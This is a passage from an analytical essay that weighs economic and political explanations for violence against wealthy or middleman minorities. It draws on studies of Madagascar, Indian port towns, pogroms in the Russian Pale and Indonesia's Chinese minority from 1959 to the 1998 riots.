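Madagascar is a better comparison because two long-settled trading minorities live there under the same government. The descendants of nineteenth-century Chinese migrants are mostly Catholic, often marry Malagasy people and bury their dead in the municipal cemetery. The Indian minority, known as Karana, marries within the group. Bramoullé and Morault report that the two groups are about equally wealthy but that the Indians suffer more kidnappings and attacks on shops. According to CNRS Le Journal's *Minorités riches*, kidnappers took 15 people in 2017 from an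 Indian community of about 15,000. Newer Chinese migrants, who mix less with the Malagasy, also attract more hostility than the old Chinese families. These differences are reasonable evidence that social ties protect a minority, but weaker evidence about the role of rulers, because people can kidnap for ransom without a politician directing them.

Bramoullé and Morault also cite Thailand, where the Chinese have intermarried widely and meet little hostility. But peace may be as much a cause of intermarriage as a result of it. They recognize that the degree of mixing is a choice. A ruler may discourage mixed marriages to keep a scapegoat available, and a minority that remembers past attacks may stay separate so it can leave quickly.

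### How well the model fits real rulers

Bramoullé and Morault compare 34 non-democracies that had a rich ethnic minority with 37 that had only other minorities, mostly using data from 1989 to 2005. Attacks on the state were less frequent in the countries with a rich minority. Rich minorities also spent more years in conflict with other communities than poorer minorities did, especially where their culture differed sharply from the majority's. Scapegoating would produce both patterns, but some of the differences are not statistically significant, the comparison does not adjust for other differences between the countries, and the data include conflicts that the minority may have started.

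The timing of some attacks also fits this explanation. President Moi of Kenya turned on Indian merchants after food shortages in the early 1980s, and pogroms in the Russian Empire were most likely when bad harvests coincided with political turmoil. The rulers' methods fit less well, because Bramoullé and Morault give no example of a ruler who cut a minority's taxes so that a crowd would rob it. The rulers in their examples make accusations instead. In 1992 and 1996, officials in Ivory Coast carried out well-publicized sweeps for tax evaders in the commercial districts of Abidjan, and newspapers printed the names and photographs of Lebanese offenders. Bramoullé and Morault reply that propaganda and tax policy are substitutes, and that a ruler who controls the media can redirect violence more easily. That is plausible, but it means the cases support the general idea of scapegoating rather than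 the particular calculation in the model.

Another important assumption of the model is that the minority can do nothing to defend itself. If μ is 0.24 in the example of the ruler with rents of 40, attacking the minority would raise the majority's income from 300 to 304. If the minority could pay the majority 4 in advance, the majority would have no reason to attack, and the minority would keep 96 of its 100. Bramoullé and Morault acknowledge that real minorities try to buy peace and sometimes support the opposition, but they argue that a determined autocrat can usually enforce his decision to sacrifice them. He has a motive to do so, because the majority would turn on him if the minority gave away enough to become poorer than he is.

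Other omissions probably make the model too pessimistic. It covers a single period, so the ruler loses no future taxes when he lets a crowd destroy the minority. With future taxes at stake, a ruler would protect the minority more often the longer he expected to stay in office. The model also leaves out employment. Workers at a minority-owned factory would lose their wages if it burned, although low pay and bad treatment could make them more hostile.

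This explanation depends most on the assumption that a crowd attacks only one elite. If rioters would attack the ruler and the minority at the same time, the ruler could not save himself by directing their anger at the minority.

### Why people accept a substitute

The crowd in this model has no false beliefs about who caused its poverty, but real scapegoating usually involves blame. *Utilitarian Beliefs in Social Networks* (2024) presents another formal model, in which a leader fears that people will hold him responsible for a disaster with no obvious culprit. He needs to accuse a group that the majority can connect with the disaster and that is small enough for him to gain more supporters than he loses. A group that visibly controls the sale of rice, for example, would be easy to blame for a rice shortage.

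People may not even need to believe the accusation. Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2023), in *Shifting Punishment onto Minorities*, tested this in eastern Slovakia, where the Roma are a poor and widely disliked minority. They told 337 students from the Slovak majority about three strangers who had each earned 8 euros. One had been able to destroy some or all of another's earnings, with no benefit to himself, and the third had done nothing. The students could not punish the wrongdoer in this part of the experiment, but they could pay 10 cents for each euro they cut from the third person's earnings.

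About 23 percent of the students punished the bystander. When the wrongdoer did harm, students passed on more than twice as much punishment to a Roma bystander as to a Slovak one. When there was no harm, they treated the two alike. The students knew the bystander was innocent, and they gained nothing by punishing him, so neither false belief nor greed explains the result. The experiment shows that people can redirect anger at an innocent group without a leader's encouragement. But the Roma are a poor minority. If a low reputation is enough to attract misdirected anger, wealth may matter less than Chua, or Bramoullé and Morault, suppose.

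### Politicians who compete by spreading hatred

Glaeser (2004) adds elections to the argument in *The Political Economy of Hatred*, which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* the following year. Edward Glaeser, a Harvard economist, treats hatred as something politicians supply and voters accept. In his model, two candidates propose different levels of redistribution from rich to poor, and either can pay to spread a story that a minority is dangerous. Voters hear the story, decide whether to check it and whether to avoid the minority, and then vote.

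Voters have some reason to believe the warnings they hear, because some are true. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a minority is dangerous, and that politicians invent stories about harmless groups 20 percent of the time. A voter who hears a story and reasons correctly will put the chance of danger at about 36 percent. He could investigate, but his vote will not decide the election, so he gains almost nothing by voting with better information. He will check only if the truth would help him in private life, for example by sparing him the expense of avoiding the minority's shops. Most people who rarely deal with the minority will not check.

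A voter who fears a minority wants it to have less money, because he expects a dangerous group to do more harm when it is rich. In a country where the average income is 100 and nobody hates the minority, people who earn less than 100 vote for redistribution and people who earn more vote against it. Someone who earns 110 would lose a little from higher taxes, but he may vote for them anyway if he fears a rich minority that would lose far more. Hatred of a rich minority therefore helps the candidate who favours redistribution, while hatred of a poor minority helps the candidate who opposes it. Glaeser cites Chua's work as an example of the first pattern.

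*World on Fire?* (Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin 2007), an early statistical test of Chua's thesis, uses Glaeser's model to connect elections with ethnic hatred. Chua says competition for votes encourages demagogues. Glaeser explains why voters listen to them, and why a larger economic gap makes the minority a more useful target. He also finds that politicians have more to gain from attacking a group with few votes. This fits the Chinese and the Indians, who were rich but had little voting power. Bramoullé and Morault's model cannot support Chua's argument in this way, because nobody in it competes for votes.

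Once some voters hate the minority, both candidates can gain by proposing to penalize it. This resembles the ethnic outbidding that Chua describes, and Glaeser argues that constitutional bans on targeting minorities can stop it. His argument is a reason to include Chua's sixth condition, that legal limits on the winners are weak.

This support is limited because hatred wins extra votes for redistribution only from people who would otherwise have opposed it. In the basic model, those are people who earn somewhat more than the average. In a country where a tiny minority is very rich and almost everyone else is poor, few members of the majority earn that much, and the poor would vote for redistribution even if they heard no stories about the minority. The incentive to spread hatred may therefore be weaker in the very poor countries that most concern Chua, unless the candidates are competing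 over how harshly to treat the minority itself. Glaeser also says that his reasoning applies to dictators who want popular support, so elections strengthen the incentive but are not its only source.

In Glaeser's historical cases, the hatred often came from opponents of redistribution. In the American South of the 1880s and 1890s, the Populists, a party of poor farmers, sought black votes, and conservatives responded with stories of black crime. Glaeser counted articles in the *Atlanta Constitution* that mentioned black people together with murder or rape, adjusting for changes in the paper's size. Such articles became more common after the Civil War and declined after 1900, by which time the Populists had also adopted anti-black policies. Lynchings of black people rose and fell in much the same way. Glaeser argues that there was less to gain from hatred once no party sided with black voters.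 Black Southerners then faced less mob violence, but no party opposed the laws that segregated them, a political defeat that counts of hostile stories and lynchings alone would miss.

In late nineteenth-century Germany and Austria, anti-Semitism came mainly from the political right. Conservatives who defended monarchy and church used it against liberals and socialists, who supported equal rights for Jews. Karl Lueger, who built a career in Vienna on anti-Semitism, said privately that it was only a slogan to bait the masses. In Italy, by contrast, the Pope had condemned the new state, and both left and right opposed the church. Jews supported both the left and the right, and political anti-Semitism was mostly absent until the 1930s.

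Glaeser explains these cases by having the parties in his model divide over religion instead of income. The contrast with Italy makes this persuasive, though a model is hard to refute when the dividing issue can change from country to country. Glaeser's explanation also weakens Chua's use of Weimar Germany as an example. If German politicians had learned to attack Jews because Jews were on one side of a dispute over the church and the monarchy, Jewish economic success may have supplied material for the propaganda without causing it.

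Politicians can also blame a group to avoid redistribution. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2022), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, give the example of a governing coalition that never taxes wealth, so inequality rises while it is in power. Its rivals do not want a wealth tax either, but they can promise to reduce inequality just by keeping the first coalition out of office, and past inequality data will seem to support them. Such a story requires a record of the group both in and out of power. It could work against South Africa's whites or Sri Lanka's Tamils, but it would be harder to tell about the Chinese of Indonesia, who never governed.

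Glaeser expects hatred to spread most easily against people the majority seldom meets. Bezemer and Jong-A-Pin think this describes market-dominant minorities, which work in commerce and finance while most of the majority farms. But farmers regularly buy from shopkeepers and borrow from moneylenders. If ordinary contact protected a minority, small traders would be among the safest people in the country. Glaeser allows an exception where the contact is mainly abusive, and a debtor may well see his dealings with a lender that way.

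## The explanation from what the minority does for a living

Scholars of middleman minorities look for the source of hostility in the work these groups do and in whether anyone else could do it. A lender and a debtor, for example, both gain from dealing with each other in most years, but a bad harvest can turn them into enemies. In this view, hostility can arise without an election or a scheming ruler, though either could make it worse.

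### Customers, rivals and workers

The sociologist Edna Bonacich (1973), in *A Theory of Middleman Minorities*, traced the position of such groups to the first migrants' plans to return home. People who expect to leave in a few years save hard, stay close to others from their home region and avoid tying up money in land or factories. Trade and moneylending suit them because a trader can sell his stock and leave. Tailoring and market gardening suit them too, so Bonacich thought "middleman" a misleading name. Many migrants never went home, but their thrift and close ties let them undersell local firms. In San Francisco in 1909, employees worked 49 hours a week in white-owned laundries and 60 to 72 in Japanese-owned ones. In Cambodia in the early 1960s, the Chinese made up about 7 percent of the population and 95 percent of the commercial class.

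Bonacich argues that this success brings the minority into conflict with its customers, competing businesses and organized workers. In Durban, South Africa, Africans attacked Indian shops and homes in 1949. Many Africans lived in shacks on land rented from Indians at high prices, and Indian shopkeepers had been charging more for basic foods. In California, a state report written to support a law that would force the Japanese off the land said that Japanese farming families worked from daylight to dark, Sundays included, and that American farmers could not compete. In Los Angeles in 1937, a grocery clerks' union tried to recruit the employees of Japanese shops and picketed the shops when the employees refused. In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism* (1972), Bonacich had called this kind of situation a split labour market, in which employers can hire one group for much less than another to do the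 same job, and the better-paid workers try to exclude the cheaper ones or confine them to separate work.

Bonacich argues that a politician who unites customers, rivals and workers against a minority is drawing on each group's own grievance rather than picking an innocent victim. These grievances explain resentment better than they explain massacre or expulsion. She attributes extreme measures to the failure of mild ones. For example, when governments in Southeast Asia reserved trading licences for local businessmen, some of these men sold their licences to Chinese firms, which had the capital and contacts to use them. Officials then tried harsher measures. This plausibly explains why policies escalate, but not why one government stops at licences while another expels a whole community, including its clerks and children.

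In *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), the political scientist Donald Horowitz disputed the role of customers, arguing that they often tolerate foreign traders and that hostility comes mainly from business rivals and political competitors. A farmer may complain about the price of cloth but still want the shop to stay, whereas a man who wants to open his own shop gains if the foreigner leaves. If Horowitz is right, a minority should be safest where the majority has no traders of its own. Bonacich's examples cannot test this, because she chose cases where hostility was already acute. A test would need to compare places where the minority did different kinds of work, including places where violence could have happened but did not.

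### Ports where Hindus and Muslims needed each other

*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) provides one such test, using towns in India and its neighbours. Saumitra Jha, an economist at Stanford, begins with a model in which local people and outsiders meet repeatedly. Each person can produce goods, attack someone or leave town, and leaving is easier for outsiders.

Suppose a local weaver earns an extra 10 a year (the figures are invented) because a foreign merchant ships his cloth abroad. He could rob the merchant of 50, but the merchants would then leave. If he expects to trade for ten more years, he would lose 100 to gain 50, so he leaves the merchant alone. If he expects only three more years of trade, he would lose 30, so robbery pays. A foreign weaver would be in more danger than the merchant, because driving him out removes a competitor and costs the local weaver nothing.

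Jha calls the relation between weaver and merchant complementarity, because each supplies something that makes the other's work more valuable. It protects the merchant only if local people cannot copy or seize what makes him useful. They can seize land, machines or stock, and can learn a simple skill. The merchant is also safer if the gains are shared. When many merchants compete for the cloth, each makes less profit and the weaver gets a better price, so there is less to steal and the weaver has more to lose from an attack. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, an introduction to a podcast interview with Jha, adds that the weaker group should be able to threaten to leave. In the model, though, the ability to leave helps only a supplier. A competitor who can leave easily is a more tempting target, because a single attack may drive him out.

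Muslim merchants in the medieval Indian Ocean met these conditions unusually well. The world's largest textile market at the time formed around the pilgrimage to Mecca, and only Muslims could enter the city. Hindus could not steal the merchants' network of contacts, which stretched to Arabia and was too large to copy. Overland routes were easier to copy because local traders could divide them into short stages. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the sea trade, so competition limited profits. Jha contrasts this openness with the trading networks of the Chinese in Indonesia and the Indians in East Africa, which were much harder for outsiders to enter.

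To see whether this history affected later violence, Jha identified 59 towns that had traded overseas before the eighteenth century without European involvement. About 10 percent of them had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, compared with about 42 percent of other towns. After adjusting for geography and medieval history in a sample of 248 towns with complete records, he found that the old ports had about a fifth as many riots as other towns. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed, so researchers would normally expect more violence there.

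Merchants may have chosen places that were already peaceful. Jha therefore looked at natural harbours, which attracted medieval ships regardless of how tolerant the residents were. Estimates based on harbours also link medieval ports to fewer riots, but they are imprecise. Only 17 percent of the towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports had a riot, so part of the unadjusted gap in riots between medieval ports and other towns may come from their location. Two further comparisons support Jha's explanation. Thirteen medieval ports had silted up by 1901 and lost their shipping, yet they remained less prone to riots. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than others after similar adjustments, so sea trade in general does not seem to be the cause.

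The inland city of Ahmadabad and the port of Surat are less than 140 miles apart, and about an eighth of each city's population is Muslim. In Ahmadabad, a seat of Muslim rulers, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same wealthy patrons. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting and more than 324 deaths, while a newspaper called Surat an "oasis of peace". Jha also expects competition for patronage in towns that had housed a mint under the Mughal emperors. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns had about twice as many riots as similar towns, but the difference shrinks and becomes statistically uncertain when he compares towns within the same province.

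Muslims had lost their dominance of the sea trade by the early eighteenth century. Fear of losing that trade could not have prevented riots in 1900, so Jha has to explain why peace outlasted it. He argues that people in the ports had built habits and organizations to protect the peace. The Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a long-standing centre in Surat, pay for clinics that serve other groups, and their religious leader can tell members which business to enter. Many Bohras sell hardware, glass or leather, trades that higher-caste Hindus have traditionally avoided. Many Hindus also stayed out of shipping because they regarded sea travel as polluting. Surveys from 2005 fit this account. In districts governed from an old port, Muslims made up about 18 percent of the urban population but nearly 40 percent of small traders, and they were about as wealthy as their neighbours.

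Jha's evidence therefore concerns arrangements that grew out of complementarity over centuries. A minority with a useful trade may not yet have them. The evidence also complicates Chua's account of elections. Between 1950 and 1995, Indian towns were less likely to have a riot in years when more parties were serious contenders in their state. Jha follows the political scientist Steven Wilkinson in arguing that close competition makes Muslim votes valuable, which gives politicians a reason to prevent violence. The old ports' advantage over other towns was largest shortly before elections in states with weak party competition, where Muslims could least rely on politicians. But competition for votes would do little to protect a minority as small as the Chinese in the Philippines.

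### Debts that borrowers could not pay

The Jews of the Russian Empire also did work that their neighbours needed, but it did not keep them safe. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) studied the Pale of Settlement, the empire's western provinces. Jews were 11 percent of the population there, but 92 percent of grain traders and 37 percent of moneylenders. The three economists divided the region into 576 squares and recorded whether each had a pogrom, a mob attack on Jews, in every year from 1800 to 1927. They inferred crop failures mainly from reconstructed temperatures, because very hot springs ruined the grain. They counted a year as politically turbulent if it included, or followed, an event such as an assassination of the tsar, a defeat in war or a revolution.

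In an average year, the chance of a pogrom in a given square was about 0.5 percent. During political turmoil, a local crop failure raised it by 2.9 percentage points and a sharp rise in grain prices across the region raised it by 3.8. In calm years, neither had any measurable effect. The famine of 1891 was the empire's largest, but it came at a stable time and no pogroms followed.

The danger also depended on which jobs Jews did. Grosfeld and colleagues estimate that when a crop failure, high grain prices and political turmoil occurred together, the chance of a pogrom stayed at about zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders. It reached 12.5 percent where Jews held all of these jobs. Places where Jews dominated crafts, transport or trade in other goods were not at greater risk.

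Grosfeld and colleagues explain this pattern through debt. Moneylenders gave peasants loans at planting time, and grain traders let customers pay later. After a bad harvest, a lender would often postpone or forgive a debt because he expected to do business with the same family for years, which in effect insured the family against crop failure. Political turmoil ended that expectation. When revolutionaries killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881, peasants feared that his successor would restore serfdom, and lenders could not count on future business with people who might soon lose their freedom. Lenders therefore wanted their money at once, in a year when peasants could not repay them, and peasants who expected this demand turned to violence.

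Both sides make the same kind of calculation as the invented weaver. The relationship protects the minority as long as each party expects it to last, and a crisis can end that expectation even if neither group's opinion of the other has changed. Legal reform may have this effect, as war and revolution can. In the Deccan region of India, riots against moneylenders broke out in the late nineteenth century after British legal reforms had disrupted similar long-term lending.

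Grosfeld and colleagues infer this explanation from when and where pogroms happened instead of from records of who called in which loan, and this is its main weakness. Some indirect support comes from districts that grew more wheat for sale, where farmers probably had larger reserves and needed less credit. Harvest shocks did less harm there. The result also survives adjustments for earlier anti-Jewish violence and for the publication of antisemitic books in the eighteenth century, which makes it less likely that Jews simply became lenders in places where people already hated them more. Even among neighbouring squares that suffered the same shocks, pogroms were 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points more likely where Jews had an above-average share of lending or grain trading.

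Grosfeld and colleagues regard their findings as evidence against scapegoating. If Christians had blamed Jews for every misfortune, tailors and cloth merchants should have been in as much danger as grain traders, and the famine of 1891 should have led to attacks. The authorities also arrested 3,675 people for taking part in the pogroms of 1881, which is strong evidence against a state plot. The findings are weaker evidence against scapegoating of a group that people can connect with the disaster, as they could connect grain traders with expensive bread. Antisemitic circles spread a rumour in 1881 that Jews had killed the tsar, and monarchist gangs organized some of the largest pogroms of 1903 to 1906. Agitators helped to start the violence, though debt may explain where it was likely.

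The scapegoating model of Bramoullé and Morault fits the timing of the pogroms, but it cannot explain why trading grain was more dangerous than trading cloth. Most Jews in the Pale were also poor, and historians suggest that they were on average poorer than the majority, so a minority's role in the economy can expose it to violence even when the minority is not rich.

The timing of the pogroms also fits Chua's thesis poorly. The pogroms of 1881 and 1882 happened under an autocracy with no national elections. The next wave overlapped with the revolution that gave Russia its first parliament, and the last with the civil war that followed the revolutions of 1917. All three periods were uncertain, but only the second looks much like democratization. This supports Ginsburg's suggestion that a change of regime in any direction can endanger a minority. The breakdown of order added a separate danger.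 After 1917, pogroms were much more closely related to the size of the local Jewish population than before, which suggests that the collapse of policing exposed Jews whatever work they did.

### When someone else can do the job

Horowitz's claim that customers tolerate foreign traders does not fit the Pale well. Pogroms there were most common where Jews had nearly all of the grain trade. If business rivals had been the main attackers, pogroms should have been most common where Christians had a substantial share of it. But events in Germany after the Reformation suggest that rivals can be dangerous too. The Catholic Church had banned Christians from lending at interest, which left much of the business to Jews. Protestants lifted the ban and began to lend. According to Grosfeld and colleagues' summary of a study by the economists Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali (2019), antisemitic violence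 then broke out in the Protestant parts of Germany but not in the Catholic parts.

Religion and lending changed together in the Protestant areas, so simply comparing the two regions cannot show which mattered more. Martin Luther's attacks on Jews might have produced a similar difference. Better evidence comes from cities where Jews had already worked as moneylenders. Hostility increased most there, which competition explains more easily than preaching does.

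Grosfeld and colleagues report the opposite result for an earlier crisis in Western Europe. When mobs blamed Jews for the Black Death in the fourteenth century, they spared towns where Jews provided loans and trade. Their explanation has difficulty accounting for this, because a plague that killed much of the population must have made future business at least as uncertain as the death of a tsar did. The difference may be that medieval rulers borrowed from Jews and so had their own reason to protect them, whereas the lenders of the Pale served peasants and townspeople and had no such connection with the crown.

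Bonacich and Jha seem to disagree about whether being hard to replace protects a minority. Jha argues that it does, while Bonacich thinks that governments resort to extreme measures because they cannot dislodge these groups by milder ones. They can both be right, depending on why nobody else does the work. Few Hindus in the old ports wanted to go to sea, so Muslim shippers were not taking work they wanted. The Southeast Asian businessmen who sold their licences did want to trade but lacked capital and contacts, so the efficiency of Chinese firms was an obstacle to them. A minority is likely to be safer when it does work that the majority needs but does not want to do.

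A minority is safer when it is useful to the people who decide whether to attack it than when it is useful to the country as a whole. Batavia's economy broke down after the massacre of its Chinese in 1740, and Uganda lost most of its traders when Idi Amin expelled the Asians in 1972. In each case everyone shared the damage, while looters kept what they took and new shop owners gained businesses. Rulers can also protect a minority for selfish reasons. In an extension of Jha's model, a local strongman protects the outsiders in return for payments, but the protection lasts only as long as he does.

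Chua's six conditions include a poor majority but not one that competes with the minority, and adding competition would change some of her predictions. If rivals are the greater threat, a minority could be less safe in a country where the majority is growing richer and opening its own shops than in one where almost everyone still farms. Her proposals for better schools and secure land titles would help create those rivals. They might also give more people property to lose in a riot, and neither Jha nor Grosfeld and colleagues measure which effect is larger.

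## Indonesia: the Chinese minority in 1959, 1965, 1998 and under democracy

Business rivals were behind the first large measure independent Indonesia took against its Chinese minority. In the 1950s, Muslim traders wanted the village shops and rice mills that Chinese families ran, and several political parties took up their cause. Indonesia was then a parliamentary democracy and held a free general election in 1955. From 1950 its governments reserved import licences for indigenous businessmen, and in 1956 Assaat, a former acting president, campaigned for the state to favour them in other trades too. But there were no anti-Chinese riots under this democracy, according to Writenet's *Crisis and Transition, Catastrophe and Progress* (1998), a research network's analysis of Suharto's fall.

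### The ban on rural trade

In May 1959 the trade minister, a member of the Muslim party Nahdlatul Ulama, ordered foreign nationals to leave rural retail trade by the end of the year. President Sukarno confirmed the ban in November. Foreigners had to close their village shops or hand them over to Indonesian citizens or cooperatives. The regulation did not mention ethnicity, but nearly all the foreign village shopkeepers were Chinese. Many had lived in Indonesia all their lives. Some did not know whether they counted as foreigners, because a 1955 treaty requiring dual nationals to choose between Indonesian and Chinese citizenship had not yet come into force.

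The army made the ban harsher. In West Java the regional commander forbade foreign Chinese even to live in villages, and soldiers evicted families who stayed. More than 100,000 people left for China in 1960, many on ships Beijing had sent. The villages lost shops, buyers for their crops and a source of credit.

Indonesia was becoming less democratic throughout this period. It had been under martial law since 1957. In July 1959 Sukarno dissolved the elected assembly that was writing a constitution and restored an older one that gave the president wide powers. The general election due that year never took place, and in March 1960 he dissolved parliament. The origin of the ban fits Chua's argument, since a party politician was offering his supporters something the minority had. But the army carried out the evictions, and both the evictions and the exodus happened while voters were losing their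 say.

Chua points out that Sukarno's nationalizations explicitly targeted the Chinese as well as the Dutch, and that he transferred much of the country's finance, mining, foreign trade, rice and batik business to indigenous owners. This supports her early argument that ethnic nationalism drives confiscation, but it gives little support to her later argument about elections, because the largest seizures began under martial law.

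### Killings and expulsions, 1965 to 1967

On the night of 30 September 1965, a group of soldiers abducted and killed six generals in Jakarta. The army under Suharto blamed the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI), and over the following months soldiers and civilian militias killed about half a million people. Cribb and Coppel (2009), in *A genocide that never was*, argue that the victims were overwhelmingly members and associates of the PKI, and that Chinese Indonesians suffered serious harassment but relatively few deaths. Western writers have often described the killings as a massacre of the Chinese, which Cribb and Coppel call a myth.

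Charles Coppel, a historian of the Chinese in Indonesia, concluded in 1983 that the number of Chinese dead could hardly have exceeded about 2,000. He repeated the estimate in a 2006 letter in Eureka Street, *1965 genocide of Indonesian Chinese did not occur*. He suggested that others had arrived at much higher estimates because they knew that many Indonesians associated the Chinese with communism and that the army was killing communists, and so assumed that many of the dead must be Chinese. If half a million people were killed, 2,000 would be 0.4 percent of them. Chinese Indonesians were 1.2 percent of the population even by the low census count of 2010, so on these figures they were less likely to die in the killings than other Indonesians. This may be partly because the 1959 ban had already driven many of them out of the countryside, where much of the killing took place.

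Cribb and Coppel trace the myth to the way people since the seventeenth century have compared the Chinese in Indonesia with the Jews of Europe and therefore expected pogroms. The comparison makes it easy to mistake a political massacre for an ethnic one. This warning also applies to Chua, who introduces the Chinese of Southeast Asia in her 1999 lecture as the "Jews of the Orient".

In *Why Not Genocide?* (2013), the historian Jess Melvin accepts that most victims were indigenous Indonesians but disputes the claim that nobody singled out the Chinese. Melvin used army records and interviews with survivors to reconstruct events in Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra. In October 1965, the army and its allies there treated Chinese members of the PKI like any other members. They then turned on Baperki, an organization for Indonesian citizens of Chinese descent that had close links with the party.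 In the town of Langsa, an army officer summoned Baperki's leaders and told them that Baperki was involved in the coup attempt. A week later, the leaders declared the branch dissolved and attached a list of its 148 members. Melvin does not know what happened to the people listed, but the army used such lists elsewhere in Aceh to choose whom to kill.

A third wave of attacks, in early 1966, reached people with no tie to the PKI. Someone marked the houses of Chinese families in Banda Aceh with red paint, and the next day student militias stoned them and beat some of the residents. These families belonged to a network that sympathized with Beijing. Families that supported Taiwan's Kuomintang were allied with the army, and some who owned shops in Banda Aceh were later allowed to stay in the province. This suggests that wealth was not the main reason for the attacks in that city.

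In the town of Lhokseumawe the army lost control of the campaign. In April 1966 students and other residents marched through the town with anti-Chinese banners. When they tried to wreck Chinese shops, soldiers held them back, an officer struck a student with his baton, and a soldier's bullet killed a schoolboy. The crowd turned on the army, and some demanded that the soldier hang. After all-night talks, the local authorities gave the students permission to round up Chinese nationals. The students brought 304 people, stripped to their underwear, to the yard of the regent's office and handed them over to the military commander. Melvin infers from the order of events that the army stopped protecting its Chinese allies because it needed to divert the protesters' anger from itself. If so, its choice closely resembles the one facing the ruler in Bramoullé and Morault's model.

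On 8 May 1966 Aceh's military commander ordered all "alien Chinese" to leave by 17 August. At least 10,000 people fled, and about 4,000 of them eventually reached China by ship. Melvin makes a convincing case that the Chinese of Aceh were attacked for being Chinese, but her evidence does not overturn Cribb and Coppel's account of the country as a whole. The army's chronology records 21 Chinese dead in the province. It probably omits victims whose bodies were not displayed in public, and the fate of the 304 is unknown. But even ten times as many deaths would be a tiny part of the half million people killed nationwide.

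Coppel's estimate does not cover the 1967 killings in West Kalimantan, on the island of Borneo. Many of the Chinese there descended from gold miners who had arrived in the eighteenth century, and they farmed or kept small shops in the interior. The army was fighting communist guerrillas, mostly ethnic Chinese from neighbouring Sarawak, whom Sukarno's government had trained for its conflict with Malaysia. Officers wanted to cut the guerrillas off from villagers who might feed them, so from October 1967 they encouraged the Dayaks, the indigenous people of the interior, to drive the Chinese out. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to several thousand, and at least 50,000 people fled to the coastal towns, where more died in crowded camps.

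These were probably the deadliest attacks on Chinese Indonesians since independence. Chua's thesis explains them badly because Indonesia held no general election between 1955 and 1971, the army had a military reason to remove the Chinese, and many of the victims were farmers no richer than their neighbours. Local people gained land and shops, which may explain why some joined the attacks, but they needed the army's encouragement to act.

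### Suharto's bargain

While soldiers were emptying the villages of West Kalimantan, Suharto was relying on Chinese businessmen to revive the economy. The best known was Liem Sioe Liong, founder of the Salim Group, who had supplied Suharto's troops in Central Java in the 1950s. Under the new regime he received a lucrative share of clove imports and a near-monopoly on flour milling. In return, businessmen like him gave money to Suharto's family, Suharto's foundations and the army.

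Ordinary Chinese Indonesians gained little from this bargain and suffered much of the harm it caused. The regime closed Chinese-language schools and banned Chinese script in public. In 1967 it confined Chinese religious customs and festivals to the home, and it urged people to adopt Indonesian-sounding names. It later required citizens of Chinese descent to show a special certificate of citizenship to apply for a passport or enroll at a university. Together with their exclusion from politics and the army, these rules left the Chinese dependent on the goodwill of officials.

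The policy's stated aim was assimilation, but it had the opposite effect, according to Indonesia at Melbourne's *Could violence against the ethnic Chinese in Indonesia happen again?* (2018). By outlawing signs of Chinese identity, the regime made Chinese Indonesians more conspicuous and easier to blame. Mixed ancestry did not remove the label "Chinese" either. Reid (2001), in *"Outsider" Status and Economic Success in Suharto's Indonesia*, begins with an Indonesian visitor who described himself as Chinese even though he had quite a few Javanese or Balinese ancestors. The state therefore contributed a good deal to the first of Chua's conditions, a group that the majority regards as an outsider.

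Anti-Chinese riots broke out several times under Suharto and became more frequent and intense in the 1990s. Writenet attributes this partly to anger at economic growth that benefited corrupt officials and a business class many people considered foreign. It also cites intrigues within the regime and the state's new encouragement of Islam in public life, which emboldened some Muslim groups. The anger over growth is the best Indonesian evidence for the market half of Chua's thesis. Resentment grew after the government deregulated banking and trade in the 1980s, even though incomes were rising, but it did so under a dictator who allowed no real electoral competition.

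### The financial crisis

The Asian financial crisis reached Indonesia in the second half of 1997. On 22 January 1998 the rupiah fell to 17,000 to the dollar, about a sixth of its former value, and by February inflation was above 50 percent. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending Indonesia money, wanted the government to stop holding down food prices. Suharto's officials kept prices low and blamed traders for the shortages. The attorney general announced a campaign against hoarders, and soldiers and police searched shops and warehouses. Some Muslim organizations repeated the accusation and said the hoarders were Chinese.

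After a bomb exploded in a Jakarta apartment in January, officials also accused Sofyan Wanandi, a Chinese tycoon and former confidant of Suharto, of plotting with a small left-wing party to destabilize the government. As Indonesia at Melbourne notes, Wanandi was a well-known anti-communist, so people in politics found the charge absurd. But it could still persuade a public that had heard for thirty years that the Chinese were linked to the left. His accusers included General Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's son-in-law, and Fadli Zon, a young Muslim activist.

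In January and February 1998, crowds in small towns across Java attacked Chinese shops. The first attacks followed rumours of hoarding and seem to have been spontaneous. Later ones spread beyond food shops, and investigators found that hired thugs had started them. Local soldiers and police in parts of Java knew how the attacks worked but did not protect the shopkeepers. This fits the scapegoating explanation closely. Suharto was unpopular and faced a crisis he could not solve, officials blamed the Chinese, who controlled the sale of food, and the security forces let crowds attack them. In March, an assembly full of Suharto's appointees gave him a seventh term.

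### The riots of May 1998

On 4 May the government cut fuel subsidies. Overnight the price of petrol rose by 70 percent, and the price of kerosene, which the poor used for cooking, rose by 25 percent. Riots began the same day in Medan, Sumatra's largest city. Students had been demonstrating for political reform since March, and their protests now spread from the campuses into the streets. On 12 May security forces shot students dead at Trisakti University in Jakarta. Rioting started near the university the next day. On 14 May it broke out across the city almost simultaneously, mostly between eight and ten in the morning, and died down over the following two days. There were also riots in Solo and several other cities that week.

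Crowds looted and burned shops, malls and houses, most of them Chinese-owned. The National Commission on Human Rights counted 40 shopping centres and 2,479 shophouses burned in Jakarta (Della-Giacoma 1998). About 150,000 of the city's residents, mainly ethnic Chinese and Western expatriates, left the country, though most soon returned. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia: The Damaging Debate on Rapes of Ethnic Chinese Women* describes a young woman who smashed both feet when she jumped from a fourth floor to escape a mob.

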